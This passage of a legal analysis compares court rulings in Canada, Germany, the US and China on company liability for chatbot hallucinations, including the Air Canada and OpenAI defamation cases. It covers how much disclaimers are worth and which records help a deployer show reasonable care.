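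The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai's October 2026 comparison for the privacy association IAPP, gives the court's reasons. An AI system isn't a legal person, so its promise didn't bind the company. The chatbot was a service, not a product subject to strict liability, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company wasn't at fault, because it had warned users about the chatbot's limits and had safeguards against hallucination. The user also hadn't shown actual harm.

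Rivers also refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but that counted against Air Canada. The two rulings are compatible because Moffatt had lost money by relying on false information about an existing policy, whereas the Hangzhou user was trying to enforce a new promise. The Hangzhou reasoning probably wouldn't protect a shop whose assistant offers a discount on the shop's own goods, since a customer could much more reasonably take that as the shop's offer.

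MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports on a second Chinese case, probably the other one in Cai's comparison. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reportedly held an AI company liable for false information that damaged someone's reputation, but did not apply strict liability. This may be the case in OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), in which Baidu's AI falsely claimed that a lawyer had a criminal conviction and a court ordered an apology. That entry is also AI-generated, so the match is uncertain.

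### What separates the four rulings

| | Air Canada | Google | OpenAI | Hangzhou provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the statement? | The airline, since the chatbot is part of its website | Google, since the summary is its own content | OpenAI, judged by a publisher's standard of care | The company made no promise, since AI can't make one for it |
| Who complained? | The customer who got the answer | Two companies named in it | A man named in it | The user who got the answer |
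| What harm did they show? | $650.88 | Damage to business reputation | None | None |
| Did readers have reason to doubt it? | No | No | Yes, Riehl already knew better | Yes, the company had warned of the chatbot's limits |
| Warnings and safeguards | The airline offered no evidence of care | Links, but no warning in the text | Repeated warnings and unchallenged evidence of care | Both helped to show that the company wasn't at fault |
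| Result | Must pay $812.02 | Injunction; Google announced an appeal | Claim dismissed | Claim dismissed |

Some of these differences come from the law. The publishers asked a German court for an injunction, which doesn't require proof of fault, while Moffatt, Walters and the Hangzhou user had to show that the company had been careless. Under German law, Google also had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true. Google told The Decoder that it invests heavily in the accuracy of its summaries, but that was not a defence to the claim in Munich, whereas OpenAI won one of its three grounds in Georgia with similar evidence.

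Other differences between the cases are factual and would probably matter under any of these legal systems. Riehl was about as unlikely to be deceived as a reader could be, whereas Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot. If Moffatt had opened the link and read the rule before booking, the claim would probably have failed because relying on the chatbot would no longer have been reasonable. The publishers told Google about the error but still found a similar summary eight days later, while Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction.

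Air Canada's case is the closest match for most deployers. Their assistants also answer questions about company rules, and the person most likely to be harmed is a customer who believes a wrong answer. The Munich court's reasoning applies less directly to them because it relied partly on Google's control over its algorithms, and a business that rents a model has much less control.

### How much a warning is worth

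Warnings helped OpenAI by affecting how a reasonable reader would understand ChatGPT's output and by serving as evidence of reasonable care. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) quotes Cason's approval of "robust and recurrent warnings to users". OpenAI's terms of use told people not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information", according to AEI, a US think tank.

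The most useful warning was probably ChatGPT's reply to Riehl that it couldn't open the link. That was a correct abstention, and Walters would have had nothing to sue over if ChatGPT had given the same reply when Riehl asked again.

Walters objected that disclaimers shouldn't excuse defamation. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a court filing in which he called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", someone who admits that a story may be untrue but tells it anyway. Goldman makes the related point that if OpenAI's disclaimers could defeat any such claim, there would be no reason to bring one. The person defamed also usually doesn't see the disclaimer.

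It is unclear whether a warning would have protected Google or Air Canada from liability. The Munich court noted that the summaries lacked one, so a prominent warning might have helped Google, but the court's rule about headlines suggests otherwise. Rivers' decision did not mention a disclaimer. A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes could have made Moffatt's reliance on it look less reasonable, but an airline would not have a strong case if it invited customers to ask about fares and then told them not to believe the answers.

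Courts may also give disclaimers more weight than their effect on users justifies. In the experiments covered by Blanchard's review, general disclaimers did little to help people tell good advice from bad, so a deployer could improve its legal position with a disclaimer that barely protects its customers.

### Records that could show reasonable care

Air Canada lost partly because it brought little evidence. It didn't explain how its chatbot worked, what anyone had done to check it, or what the tariff said. The table lists records that would help a deployer in a similar dispute.

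| Point in dispute | Record to keep | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| How the assistant worked | The model, instructions and documents in use on each date | Air Canada supplied no information about its chatbot |
| What the user saw | The whole conversation, with its links and any warning on the screen | Moffatt's screenshot proved what the chatbot had told them |
| Whether the sources supported the answer | The retrieved passages | The Munich court expected Google to make this comparison |
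| What care came before release | Test questions, results, the minimum score and the repairs | Nobody challenged OpenAI's evidence of its efforts |
| What followed a complaint | When staff received it, checked it and corrected the answer | Google knew of the complaint while similar text was still appearing |
| Which terms applied | The contract in force on the day | Without the tariff, Air Canada had no contractual defence |

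Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, gives similar advice to providers in China, including keeping incident logs and dated versions of on-screen warnings. IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* concludes from opinions by China's highest court that companies need safeguards and technical records well before anyone sues.

A deployer has to keep these records longer than many automatic deletion rules allow. Moffatt sent the screenshot 86 days after the conversation, and the tribunal ruled a year after that. An airline that deleted chats after 30 days would have had only the customer's copy and could not have checked whether other passengers had received the same reply.

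None of the four rulings sets an error rate that counts as reasonable. A deployer can still show that it chose a limit in advance, explain the choice, and produce its test results. It may also need a witness to testify about normal practice in its industry. Goldman points out that a standard based on industry practice favours OpenAI, which is large enough to set that practice itself. A small retailer would have to show what other careful retailers do, and there may not yet be much agreement on that.

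Good records can also help the other side. Air Canada's email of 8 February 2023 proves that it knew about the misleading words from that day. If the chatbot had given another passenger the same answer in March, the email would have been strong evidence of negligence. The remedy is to correct the error promptly and still keep records, since a deployer without them will struggle to prove that it took any care.

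### How far these decisions bind anyone

None of the four decisions binds other courts. Cason sits in a trial court, so other judges may find the reasoning persuasive but are free to reject it. The Munich ruling came from a first-instance court in preliminary proceedings. The Hangzhou judgment is final, but it binds only the two parties.

*Moffatt* has the least formal authority, though it may be the best-known chatbot case. Moffatt could file the order with the Provincial Court of British Columbia and enforce it like one of that court's own orders, but filing doesn't make the reasoning a precedent. Rivers decided the case on written submissions from a passenger without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee, so a better-prepared company could get a different result.

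The five elements carry much more weight than the decision itself, because Rivers took them from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 ruling by the Supreme Court of Canada. Another Canadian deployer would face the same test even if *Moffatt* had never been decided. The law is still unsettled on how much care a company must take with a generative assistant, such as whether testing before launch and checking a sample of answers each week would be enough. Rivers didn't have to decide that, because Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken any care.
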